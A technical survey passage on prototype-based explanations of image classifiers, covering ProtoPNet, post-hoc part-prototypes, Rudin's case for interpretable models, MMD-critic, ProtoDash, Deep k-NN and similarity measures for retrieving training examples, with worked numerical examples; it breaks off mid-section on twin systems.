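# Prototype-based explanations of deep networks: choosing prototypes after training or building them into the model

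## What a prototype explanation is, and where it can enter a network

A prototype-based explanation justifies a neural network's output by pointing to training examples, or parts of them, that the input resembles. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most work on prototype-based explanations concerns networks that classify photographs. Post-hoc methods look for prototypes after training, without changing the network's weights. Pre-hoc methods (many papers write "ante-hoc" or "interpretable by design") build prototypes into the architecture, so that the network computes its predictions from them.

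When a network correctly labels a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one way to explain the label is to search the training set for the three photographs with the closest internal representations and show them next to the new one. If all three are red-bellied woodpeckers, the label looks reasonable, although the three photographs had no part in computing it. ProtoPNet, the classifier in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), instead computes its answer from prototypical parts. For one such photograph, it matched the bird's head to a stored woodpecker head with a similarity score of 6.499 and its wing to a stored wing with a score of 4.392. The network weights these scores and adds them up to get a total for the species, does the same for every other species, and predicts the one with the highest total. The scores shown as the explanation are therefore the ones used to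 make the prediction.

An ordinary image classifier has two pieces. The backbone, which holds nearly all the layers, turns the photograph into an embedding, that is, a vector or a grid of vectors. In the woodpecker example a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell holds a vector of a few hundred numbers that roughly describes one patch of the picture. The classification head is the last layer, which turns the embedding into one score per class, the logit. In a common design the head has one weight vector *v* for each class, takes the inner product of *v* with the vector in every cell, and averages the results. If *x* is the grid written as a matrix with one row per cell, then

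logit = average(*x v*ᵀ).

A prototype is a training example, or a vector representing a group of them, that serves as a typical case of what the model or a class responds to. A part-prototype represents a piece of an input, such as a bird's head. The network or the explanation method compares it with single cells of the grid.

### Examples that are not prototypes

Researchers also show training examples to users for other purposes. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, sort these examples by their relation to the input and to the model. The three retrieved woodpeckers are, strictly speaking, "similar examples" because the search picks them for one input, whereas prototypes represent a class or a dataset regardless of the input. A retrieved example is both when the search runs over prototypes chosen beforehand.

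A criticism is an example that the prototypes represent poorly. If the prototypes for a species all show perched birds in profile, a blurred bird in flight would be a criticism. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that people need both, because prototypes alone rarely convey how complex a dataset is.

An influential example is one whose removal from the training set would change the prediction. Retraining the network once without each example would measure this effect directly but would take far too much computation. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) instead estimates it from the first and second derivatives of the training loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a positive score to mean that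 removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score to mean that removal should raise it. Training points with a high loss weigh more in the estimate, so an influential example may well be an outlier, nearly the opposite of a prototype. Poché and colleagues also cite evidence that the estimates are fragile in deep networks, where the mathematical assumptions behind them generally fail.

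A counterfactual is a similar case that the network labels differently. For the woodpecker, it is the closest training photograph that the network assigns to a different species. A counterfactual gives an idea of where the boundary between two classes lies, and it need not be typical of either class.

### Four places for a prototype

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. How faithful we can claim a prototype explanation to be depends on where the prototype enters the network.

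The loosest arrangement shows prototypes beside a prediction without using them to make it. Poché and colleagues note that distances between raw inputs reveal more about the data than about the model, so recent methods measure distance in the embedding or weight the input features by their importance to the model. A photograph retrieved by embedding distance is good evidence that the backbone represents it and the input similarly, but much weaker evidence about how the head turns the embedding into a label. The head gives some directions of the embedding a large weight and others none, while ordinary distance counts them all equally, so two pictures can be far apart and still receive identical logits. Chen and colleagues object that because such prototypes take no part in the computation, explanations made from them are not always faithful. *DGPExplainer* (2026), which concerns networks for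 changing graphs, also warns that extracted prototypes may be artifacts of the extraction method.

It is also possible to rewrite the existing head without changing what it computes. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, split the weight vector of each class into a small number of part-prototypes with nothing left over:

*v* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ.

Because the formula for the logit is linear, the logit splits in the same way, into one contribution for each part-prototype. The predictions don't change, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. But a vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so an exact sum doesn't show that a split into head, wing and belly is better than another exact split.

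A third option is to discard the head. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) freeze the trained backbone and give each input the class of its nearest prototype. The explanation is faithful to this new classifier, since the nearest prototype is the entire decision rule. It proves little about the original classifier, which may assign some photographs to different classes, or to the same class for different reasons. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion produces another model and is not strictly a post-hoc explanation. They also call a model "faithful" in a different sense, when its accuracy and explanations match those of its black-box counterpart (the ordinary network with the same backbone and no prototypes). A model can do well by this definition and badly by the one above, or the reverse.

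Finally, the prototypes and the backbone can train together, as in ProtoPNet. Here the score sheet lists the actual terms of the sum, which gives this option the strongest claim of the four to explain the final decision faithfully. But the sheet still begins at the embedding. It shows that a patch and a prototype lie close together, but not why. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models in *This looks like what?*, note that a match does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced it.

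A full explanation can also be too long to show. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, it would list 2,000 matches, and a user will see only the top few. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) illustrates the problem with two penguin species and five prototypes. An explanation that shows only the best match, a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8, omits a weaker match to an emperor penguin's neck patch with a score of 3, and one of the prototypes can occur in both classes. The paper concludes that such explanations need formal guarantees, in effect a proof that the matches shown are enough to determine the prediction.

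### Rudin's argument, and the practical case for post-hoc methods

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and co-author of the ProtoPNet paper, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she is mainly concerned with bail, parole and medicine, and she bases her argument on five premises.

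Rudin first argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use and that takes more than 130 factors. She expects such cases because many different models usually fit a finite dataset with nearly the best accuracy (the "Rashomon set"), and if that set is large, it probably contains an interpretable model. For images, she relies on prototype networks, which she describes as approximately as accurate as the networks they derive from. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on bird images, ProtoPNet ranges from 2.9 percentage points more accurate than its black-box counterpart to 3.5 points less accurate, depending on the backbone. Her claim is therefore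 plausible for images, but the evidence is weaker than for criminal records.

Rudin's next premise is that explanations of a black box are unfaithful. She argues that a separate explanation model must differ from the original somewhere, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the two models give the same output 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user cannot tell which. Even when the outputs match, the explanation may be unfaithful because it may use different features. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, and that model depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS itself may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

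This is a good objection to a second model that approximates the first. It has much less force against the exact rewriting by Tan and colleagues, where the explanation and the head are the same function. Rudin allows for this case when she writes that if an explanation is completely faithful, the original model was interpretable all along. Elhadri and colleagues' statement that post-hoc methods never reach perfect faithfulness therefore seems too broad. The rewriting makes only the head readable, though, and the backbone stays opaque, as it does in ProtoPNet.

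Rudin's third premise is that explanations often leave out too much to be useful. Her example is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. Tan and colleagues make the same complaint about heat maps but propose a post-hoc method as the remedy, so this premise supports prototypes over heat maps more than it supports pre-hoc methods over post-hoc ones.

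The remaining two premises concern the people who work with these models. A judge who knows something that the database lacks cannot tell how far to adjust an opaque score. COMPAS, for instance, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that. Complicated procedures also lead to mistakes. If a form has more than 130 entries and the rate of typing errors is 1%, over half of all forms will contain at least one error. Adding an explanation model means that there are two models to debug.

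Rudin therefore suggests a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She grants that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, but argues that in such settings a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

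Part-prototype networks require extra layers, specially designed losses and retraining of the whole network. According to Tan and colleagues, they are also often less accurate than their black-box counterparts. A post-hoc method avoids the retraining and cannot lower accuracy, because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *ProDG* (2026) singles out EPIC, which draws prototype-like explanations from frozen classifiers, for these reasons. Another argument for post-hoc methods is that a replacement model, however transparent, does not directly explain why a system already in use made a particular mistake.

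Practice so far does not clearly favor either approach. Elhadri and colleagues find that part-prototype models have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation in general. However, *DGPExplainer* describes post-hoc prototype methods as less studied than built-in ones.

### Accuracy, feasibility, diversity, and the bird photographs

Besides faithfulness, three things matter when comparing the methods. One is accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly, compared with that of its black-box counterpart under the same conditions. The conditions make a large difference. A ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone reaches 80.2% accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird but 74.4% on full photographs.

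Feasibility covers what a method requires before it can produce an explanation, such as retraining, tuning additional losses, memory, and access to the weights and training data. It also covers whether the method works on large datasets. Tan and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, earlier prototype networks either ran out of memory or lost a good deal of accuracy.

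Diversity is how many different things the prototypes show. Gautam and colleagues call prototypes diverse if they capture non-overlapping information in the embedding. The number of prototypes can overstate diversity because several may represent nearly the same thing (prototype collapse) and some may never be the closest one for any training example (ghost prototypes). Gautam and colleagues find that ghost prototypes are common in existing models. If a class has ten prototypes, of which six show the same head and two are ghosts, it effectively has only three.

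Most of the experiments use the CUB-200-2011 dataset (CUB for short), which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 60 for most species. Each photograph comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and labels for 312 visual attributes such as belly colour. Identifying the species is hard because some, including many sparrows, are almost indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, and because photographs of a single species vary greatly in pose, lighting and background. Wah and colleagues' baseline classified 10.3% of the uncropped photographs correctly.

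CUB suits part-prototypes unusually well because all its species share the same basic parts, and its part labels let researchers check whether a "head" prototype really lands on heads. Good results on CUB may not carry over to subjects without a shared anatomy. Caltech also warns that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, on which many backbones, including ProtoPNet's, are pretrained. Test accuracies on CUB may therefore be somewhat too high. The overlap should have less effect on the gap between a prototype model and its black-box counterpart, provided both start from the same pretrained backbone.

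## MMD-critic and ProtoDash: choosing a small set of typical examples

A few dozen representative examples can show what a dataset like CUB contains without making people look through all its photographs, and choosing them doesn't require a trained network. MMD-critic, which Kim and colleagues proposed alongside their argument for criticisms, selects a set of prototypes and then looks for examples that the set represents badly. ProtoDash extends it by giving each prototype a weight. Both select real examples, unlike k-means clustering, whose centres are averages that may match no example in the data.

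### Coverage minus redundancy

Both methods need a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that measures how similar two data points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the kernel to measure how much two collections of points differ. If *x* and *x*′ run over the data and *z* and *z*′ over the prototypes, then

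MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) − 2 · average *k*(*x*, *z*) + average *k*(*z*, *z*′).

Each average covers all pairs, including each point paired with itself. The first term depends only on the data, so the choice of prototypes cannot change it. The cross term is large when the prototypes lie close to many data points. Because of its minus sign, good coverage lowers the discrepancy. The last term is large when the prototypes resemble one another, so redundancy raises the discrepancy. MMD-critic drops the constant first term, reverses the signs and looks for the set with the highest

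score = 2 · average *k*(*x*, *z*) − average *k*(*z*, *z*′).

MMD-critic chooses prototypes greedily because trying every set is impractical. There are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten prototypes from 1,000 points. The method starts with an empty set, calculates the score the set would have with each remaining point added, adds the best one, and repeats until it has as many prototypes as the user asked for.

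Take the four points 0, 1, 2 and 10, with the kernel exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2). Neighbours such as 0 and 1 have a similarity of 0.607, the points 0 and 2 have 0.135, and the similarity of 10 to any other point is practically zero. The average similarity of point 1 to the data, itself included, is (0.607 + 1 + 0.607 + 0)/4 = 0.553. On its own, it scores 2 × 0.553 − 1 = 0.107. Points 0 and 2 each have an average of 0.435 and score −0.129, and point 10 has an average of 0.25 and scores −0.5. The greedy rule therefore picks 1. For the second prototype, the candidates compare as follows:

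| Set | 2 × average similarity to the data | Average similarity among prototypes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.989 | 0.803 | 0.185 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.989 | 0.803 | 0.185 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.803 | 0.500 | 0.303 |

The rule picks point 10, which it ranked last in the first round. Points 0 and 2 would add more coverage, but most of it repeats what point 1 already covers, so the redundancy term subtracts more than the coverage term adds.

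A high score means that the prototypes don't crowd together, but an unusual region of the data may still have none. The pair 0 and 2 scores 0.303, the same as 1 and 10, even though it leaves out the isolated point. The greedy rule picks 10 because it has already picked 1.

### When the greedy rule has a guarantee

By a theorem from 1978, a greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score has two properties besides being zero for the empty set. It must be monotone, so that adding a prototype never lowers it, and submodular, so that a prototype adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Kim and colleagues derive both properties for kernels with no negative values and the same value *k*\* for every point paired with itself, provided that no two different points have a similarity above

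*k*\* / (*n*³ + 2*n*² − 2*n* − 3),

where *n* is the number of data points. For four points the limit is 1/85, or about 0.012, and neighbours in the example are at 0.607. The guarantee doesn't cover the example, and the score there is not even monotone, since the empty set scores 0 and the set containing only point 0 scores −0.129.

For 1,000 points the limit is about one in a billion. A narrow enough Gaussian kernel always meets it, but such a kernel gives any two different points almost no similarity, so every set of a given size has nearly the same score. The guarantee seems to apply mostly where the choice of prototypes hardly matters, so evidence for the greedy rule on real data has to come from experiments.

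### Criticisms

To find criticisms, MMD-critic compares how densely the data and the prototypes surround each point:

*f*(*x*) = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) − average *k*(*x*, *z*).

This is the witness function, which Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, proposed using to find where a statistical model departs from the data. Kim and colleagues replaced the model with the set of prototypes. The function is positive where the prototypes under-represent the region around *x* and negative where they over-represent it. MMD-critic takes the absolute value, so both kinds of mismatch count. It also adds the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' kernel matrix, which discourages near-duplicates. For two criticisms with similarity *s* and a Gaussian kernel, this term is log(1 − *s*²), which drops steeply as they become alike.

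If the user asks for only one prototype from the four-point dataset, that prototype is point 1. The witness function is then 0.25 at point 10 and −0.171 at points 0 and 2, so point 10 becomes the first criticism. If the user asks for two, point 10 is also a prototype, leaving only points 0 and 2, which are quite ordinary, as candidates for criticism. Whether an example is a prototype or a criticism can therefore depend on how many prototypes the user requests.

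One reviewer of Kim and colleagues' paper thought the criticism step amounted to selecting outliers and objected that the experiments didn't compare it with any existing outlier method. A later comparison in *MARGIN* (2017) was unfavourable to MMD-critic. *MARGIN* links similar examples in a graph and picks as criticisms those where an MMD-based score varies sharply between neighbours. These criticisms had significantly higher test errors than MMD-critic's.

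### The experiments with MMD-critic

Kim and colleagues first tested the prototypes as a classifier. They gave each test digit in the USPS dataset of handwritten digits the label of its nearest prototype, measuring similarity on raw pixels. MMD-critic did about as well as or better than k-medoids (a clustering method whose centres are actual data points) and an earlier prototype-selection method. Its advantage was clearest with only a few prototypes, as there would be in a summary for human readers.

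They also ran a pilot study with people, using ImageNet photographs. Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal, for example the red fox and the kit fox among foxes, and asked which group a new photograph belonged to. Four participants, all men, answered 21 questions each, the first three of them for practice. Every participant worked under all four conditions, in a balanced order. Kim and colleagues report these averages:

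| What participants saw for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly sampled images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images (100 per species) | 56% | 1.86 |

The gap between selected and random images is large and plausible, but the evidence that criticisms help is much weaker. With four participants and standard deviations of 20 and 41 percentage points, a difference of 12.5 points could easily be chance, and participants took longer when shown criticisms. Another reviewer noted that people might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms, which the study did not test. The task also involved no trained classifier. Participants sorted animals into their true groups, so the study measured how well they understood the data.

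### Weights in ProtoDash

MMD-critic counts all its prototypes equally. In the four-point example, point 10 makes up half of the summary but only a quarter of the data. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let each prototype have its own weight, which must not be negative. If μ lists the average similarity of each candidate to the data and *K* holds the similarities between candidates, ProtoDash looks for the weights *w* that maximise

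*w*ᵀμ − ½ *w*ᵀ*K* *w*,

with at most *m* weights above zero. The two terms again stand for coverage and redundancy. At each step, ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest gradient, μ − *K* *w*, which is the part of its similarity to the data that the current prototypes don't yet account for. It then fits all the weights again.

In the example, ProtoDash starts with point 1 and gives it a weight of 0.553. The gradient at 0 and 2 is now 0.435 − 0.607 × 0.553 = 0.100, while at 10 it is still 0.250, so ProtoDash adds 10 with a weight of 0.250. The squared discrepancy is 0.050, compared with 0.115 for the same two points under equal weights. The pair 0 and 2 ties with this pair under equal weights, but its squared discrepancy cannot fall below 0.084 with any weights.

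Gurumoorthy and colleagues show that their objective is weakly submodular for any symmetric positive definite kernel, so they don't need the severe limit on similarities. But their guarantee is weaker and depends on the eigenvalues of *K*. When the data contain near-duplicates, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, and the guaranteed share of the optimum can fall close to zero too. Criticisms in ProtoDash are the examples farthest from the prototypes, or those with the least weight.

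ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used this on two years of data about a retailer's roughly 80 million customers, about 2 million of whom belonged to its loyalty programme. They selected about 1.5 million regular customers who best represented the loyalty group, and trained a model on both groups to predict spending. They tested it on the earlier records of 9,878 customers who had since joined the programme. It was more accurate than models trained on the other methods' selections or on all the customers. ProtoDash was almost as accurate as a version that evaluates the full objective for every candidate, and over three times faster.

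The retailer's experts then reported that 83 of the 100 highest-weighted prototypes had joined the loyalty programme the following year. Only about one regular customer in 8,000 is known to have joined the year before. But the prototypes were also frequent visitors and high spenders, and without a comparison one can't tell whether simply ranking customers by visits would have found the same people.

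In a test on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, each method chose 200 prototypes from 1,500 images, and each test image was given the label of its nearest prototype. When all ten digits were equally common in the test set, ProtoDash did slightly worse than k-medoids. When a single digit dominated, ProtoDash did far better, because almost all the prototypes it picked were images of that digit. This was partly because ProtoDash fitted its prototypes to the unlabelled test images, which k-medoids and MMD-critic did not use when choosing theirs.

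The last experiment ranked 40 US health questionnaires by how well prototypes from one represented the answers to another. ProtoDash's ten most important questionnaires overlapped more with a public-health expert's list than the competing methods' did. The questionnaire on early childhood best represented the one on income. Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe this as early childhood having the greatest effect on income, but similar distributions of answers are not evidence of a causal effect.

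### Using a network's embeddings

When the kernel compares raw pixels, it may rate two photographs of the same woodpecker facing in opposite directions as very different, and two unrelated birds against the same blue sky as similar. Kim and colleagues therefore ran MMD-critic on ImageNet with 2,048-dimensional embeddings from a trained network. For two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. The software library behind Xplique's *MMDCritic* also lets the user choose a network layer whose outputs the kernel compares.

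When prototypes are selected using a backbone's embeddings instead of pixels, the formulas stay the same, but the prototypes are typical of the data as the backbone represents them. If the backbone maps photographs with similar backgrounds to similar embeddings, the prototypes may represent kinds of background instead of kinds of bird. A developer can learn something about the network from these prototypes that prototypes chosen from pixels cannot show. For this reason, Poché and colleagues count selection in a model's latent space (its embeddings) as post-hoc explanation of the model.

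### Do the examples explain a decision?

Such a set describes the data or the embedding but doesn't show how the network made its decisions. The score depends only on similarities between examples and doesn't use logits or predicted classes. On raw pixels, two completely different networks therefore get the same prototypes. On embeddings, one could shuffle the species labels in the classification head while keeping the backbone unchanged. Nearly every prediction would change, but MMD-critic would still return the same photographs.

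There are several ways to take the network's decisions into account. The easiest is to select prototypes separately from the photographs that the network assigns to each class. The prototypes for "red-bellied woodpecker" are then typical of the photographs the network gives that label, including those it mislabels. Poché and colleagues suggest feeding the prototypes and criticisms to the network and checking where its predictions are wrong. They also describe M-PEER, which selects prototypes for regression models using both the training data and the model's outputs. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contrasts MMD-critic with Bayesian Teaching, which picks examples that convey how a model represents its classes. Even with these methods, a typical woodpecker photograph doesn't show whether the head or the wing led to the label.

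A more thorough change is to make the kernel depend on the whole model, including the classification head. In slides on the method, Kim and colleagues list this as future work and name the Fisher kernel, which treats two inputs as similar if training on them would move the model's parameters in similar directions. This would also change what the prototypes mean. Under some assumptions, explanations based on Fisher kernels generalise Koh and Liang's influence functions, so the selected examples might be influential more than typical.

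*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) compares MMD-critic with selecting images by how well the network's prediction withstands small pixel changes designed to overturn it. Images that keep their label after ten steps of such changes serve as prototypes, and images that lose it after one step serve as criticisms. In the paper's study of an ImageNet model, this selection beat MMD-critic, random examples and selection by the network's confidence. MMD-critic scored 50.64 with criticisms and 53.18 without them, so there was no sign of the large benefit from criticisms that the four-person pilot suggested. Selecting examples by the network's own decisions seems better for criticising a model.

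## Retrieving similar training examples from a trained network

Whereas MMD-critic and ProtoDash summarise a whole dataset, retrieval looks for the training examples closest to one input.

A developer runs every training photograph through the backbone once and stores the embeddings. When a new photograph arrives, the backbone embeds it too, a search ranks the stored embeddings by their similarity to it, and the user sees the top few photographs with their labels. Poché and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and co-workers with the idea of comparing examples by the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. Choosing a similarity measure is the difficult part, because two reasonable measures can return completely different photographs.

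### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds, for each layer of the network, the 75 training examples whose outputs at that layer have the highest cosine similarity to that of the input *x*. It then counts, over all layers, the neighbours whose label differs from a candidate label *j*. This count is the nonconformity α(*x*, *j*), and a low count means that the training data supports the label.

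To judge whether a count is low, the method uses several hundred labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. It computes

*p*ⱼ(*x*) = share of calibration examples whose own nonconformity is at least α(*x*, *j*),

and predicts the label with the largest value. That value is the prediction's credibility. The confidence is 1 minus the second-largest value.

Suppose a network with four layers receives a handwritten 8, and 280 of the 300 neighbours are eights. The nonconformity of the label 8 is 20. If 300 of 750 calibration examples have a count of 20 or more, the credibility is 0.4. This means that 40% of the calibration examples had at least as much disagreement among their neighbours, not that the prediction has a 40% chance of being right. If the next-best label has a value of 0.004, the confidence is 0.996. An input that resembles nothing in the training set can have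 high confidence and low credibility, since every label fits it badly.

On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, this classifier's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. Credibility was most useful for inputs that belonged to none of the classes. When the digit network received letters, it gave the digit it ranked highest an average probability of 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. When the house-number network received photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 52% and 15%. The method was less reliable against deliberate attacks. Papernot and McDaniel fooled it in 70% of cases by changing house-number images so that their first-layer outputs resembled those of another class, although many of the altered digits also became ambiguous to people.

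Papernot and McDaniel also used nearest neighbours to investigate a known mistake. A widely used ImageNet classifier labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier work had attributed this to skin colour. Of the photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the training set, seven showed black basketball players and three showed white ones, often with a ball of similar colour to the football in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours showed white tennis players on green lawns. They suggest that the ball contributed to the first prediction.

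The cropping is better evidence for this than the neighbours are. The search covered only training images of the predicted class, so it could return only basketball pictures, which usually contain a ball. Cropping the input tested the hypothesis drawn from the neighbours, although it also changed the rest of the frame.

Unlike the ordinary network, the full Deep k-NN classifier decides by counting neighbours. But this replaces the original network's decision rule, as a nearest-prototype classifier on a frozen backbone also does.

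### Five ways to rank the examples

Let *h* be the embedding of the input and *h*ᵢ that of training example *i*. The loss measures how far a prediction is from a label, and its gradient lists how quickly the loss changes with each of the network's weights. Let *g* be the gradient for the input and *g*ᵢ the gradient for example *i*. The correct label of a new input is unknown, so *g* uses the label that the network predicts.

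| Ranking | Score of training example *i* |
|---|---|
| Embedding distance | −‖*h* − *h*ᵢ‖² |
| Embedding cosine | cos(*h*, *h*ᵢ) |
| Gradient cosine | cos(*g*, *g*ᵢ) |
| Influence function | *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ |
| Representer value | αᵢ · *h*ᵢᵀ*h* |

The gradient cosine is high if a training step that improves the network on one example would also improve it on the other. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, show what this involves for a linear classifier. Applied to the weights of a classification head, their result is

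cos(*g*, *g*ᵢ) = cos(*r*, *r*ᵢ) · cos(*h*, *h*ᵢ).

Here the residual *r* is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, the first factor is 1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ.

A small example shows how much this matters. Let an embedding contain three numbers, for a red crown, a streaked breast and foliage in the background. The head uses the first as the logit for "woodpecker" and the second as the logit for "sparrow", and ignores the third. The input is (2, 1, 3), so the network predicts a woodpecker. The training set includes these two birds:

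| Training example | Embedding | Embedding cosine | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (1, 2, 3) | 0.929 | −0.929 |
| Woodpecker | (3, 2, 1) | 0.786 | 0.786 |

Cosine similarity between embeddings retrieves the sparrow, mostly because of the foliage. Plain distance also retrieves it (1.41 against 2.45), but cosine similarity between gradients retrieves the woodpecker.

Koh and Liang estimate the effect of removing a training example with influence functions, which also use the matrix *H* of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ gives less weight to changes in the network that would sharply increase the training loss. For a network with a million weights, *H* has a trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

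Representer values avoid this matrix. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network whose training penalises large weights in the head, with a penalty of strength λ. If training has reached a point where the gradient for the head is zero, the head's weights are a weighted sum of the *n* training embeddings. Each logit is then exactly

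logit = Σ αᵢ · *h*ᵢᵀ*h*, with αᵢ = −(1/2λ*n*) × (derivative of example *i*'s loss with respect to that logit).

Positive terms raise the logit and negative terms lower it. In the bird example, if the network met these conditions, the woodpecker would contribute about 3.0 to the logit for "woodpecker" and the sparrow about −3.5, each multiplied by the same constant. The sparrow, which looked like the best supporting example when ranked by embedding, would therefore count against the prediction. Yeh and colleagues found the negative terms informative for an image of an antelope that their network had classified as a deer. The images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes next to other animals and were labeled as the other animal.

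Most networks don't meet the conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues refit an existing network's head to imitate its original outputs under the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, this took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer values are numerically more stable than influence functions but take only the last layer into account. It also suggests that the method could be called intrinsic rather than post-hoc because it requires a regularised head.

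Even an exact sum is hard to use as an explanation when it has tens of thousands of terms. The largest terms also tend to come from unusual examples. With the standard loss for classification, αᵢ for an example's own class is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network gives that class. A typical woodpecker that the network recognises with near certainty therefore contributes almost nothing by itself, while a mislabelled or difficult one may contribute a lot. As a result, representer values are more useful for finding bad labels than for showing a user what a woodpecker normally looks like.

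### Which measures pass basic tests

Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 measures on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets, using both logistic regression and deep networks. They proposed three minimum requirements for such measures, one of which is the model randomisation test. For this test, they ranked the training examples once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings correlate strongly, the measure cannot reveal much about the trained model.

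The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked example has the label that the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two, so that frogs and aeroplanes might share a label, and trained a model on the merged labels. They then checked whether the top-ranked example for a frog was another frog. The table gives average success rates for ten of the measures.

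| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
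| Relative influence | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Only the gradient cosine did well on all three tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Influence functions and the other dot products mostly failed because of a few training examples with very long gradients. In a dot product, a gradient 20 times the usual length with a cosine of 0.1 scores twice as high as one of usual length with a cosine of 1. The same few images therefore appeared as the "most similar" examples for all kinds of inputs. Relative influence divides by the length, which corrects much of this problem.

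Some of the gradient cosine's success on the identical class test comes from its use of the labels. In the two-class bird example, if the embeddings contain no negative numbers, a bird with the wrong label can never outrank one with the right label. The subclass test is better evidence because the merged labels don't reveal the subclass. On this test, the gradient cosine scored about 12 points higher than the embedding cosine, though the results varied a lot between datasets. Embeddings from the last hidden layer did no better than raw inputs, perhaps because training a network to separate two merged classes does little to separate frogs from aeroplanes within one of them.

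Whether a good measure must always return an example from the predicted class is also debatable. Hanawa and colleagues argue that users lose trust when a network calls something a cat and the supporting example is a dog. But if the closest embeddings belong to dogs, the user has reason to doubt the prediction, and a measure that always returns a cat hides that reason. Deep k-NN's credibility score depends on this kind of disagreement between the prediction and its neighbors. Influence functions' failure to return the predicted class also doesn't show that they are bad at their original task, since the example whose removal would change the prediction most may well come from another class.

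The randomisation test is a weak test of faithfulness. Cosine similarity between last-layer embeddings passes it even though this measure, like MMD-critic, ignores the classification head.

### Twin systems

A simple way to bring the head into the comparison is to use its weights. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, pair a network with a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the same training data. Instead of activations, the second system compares contributions. For a linear head, the contribution of feature *i* is

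*c*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ,

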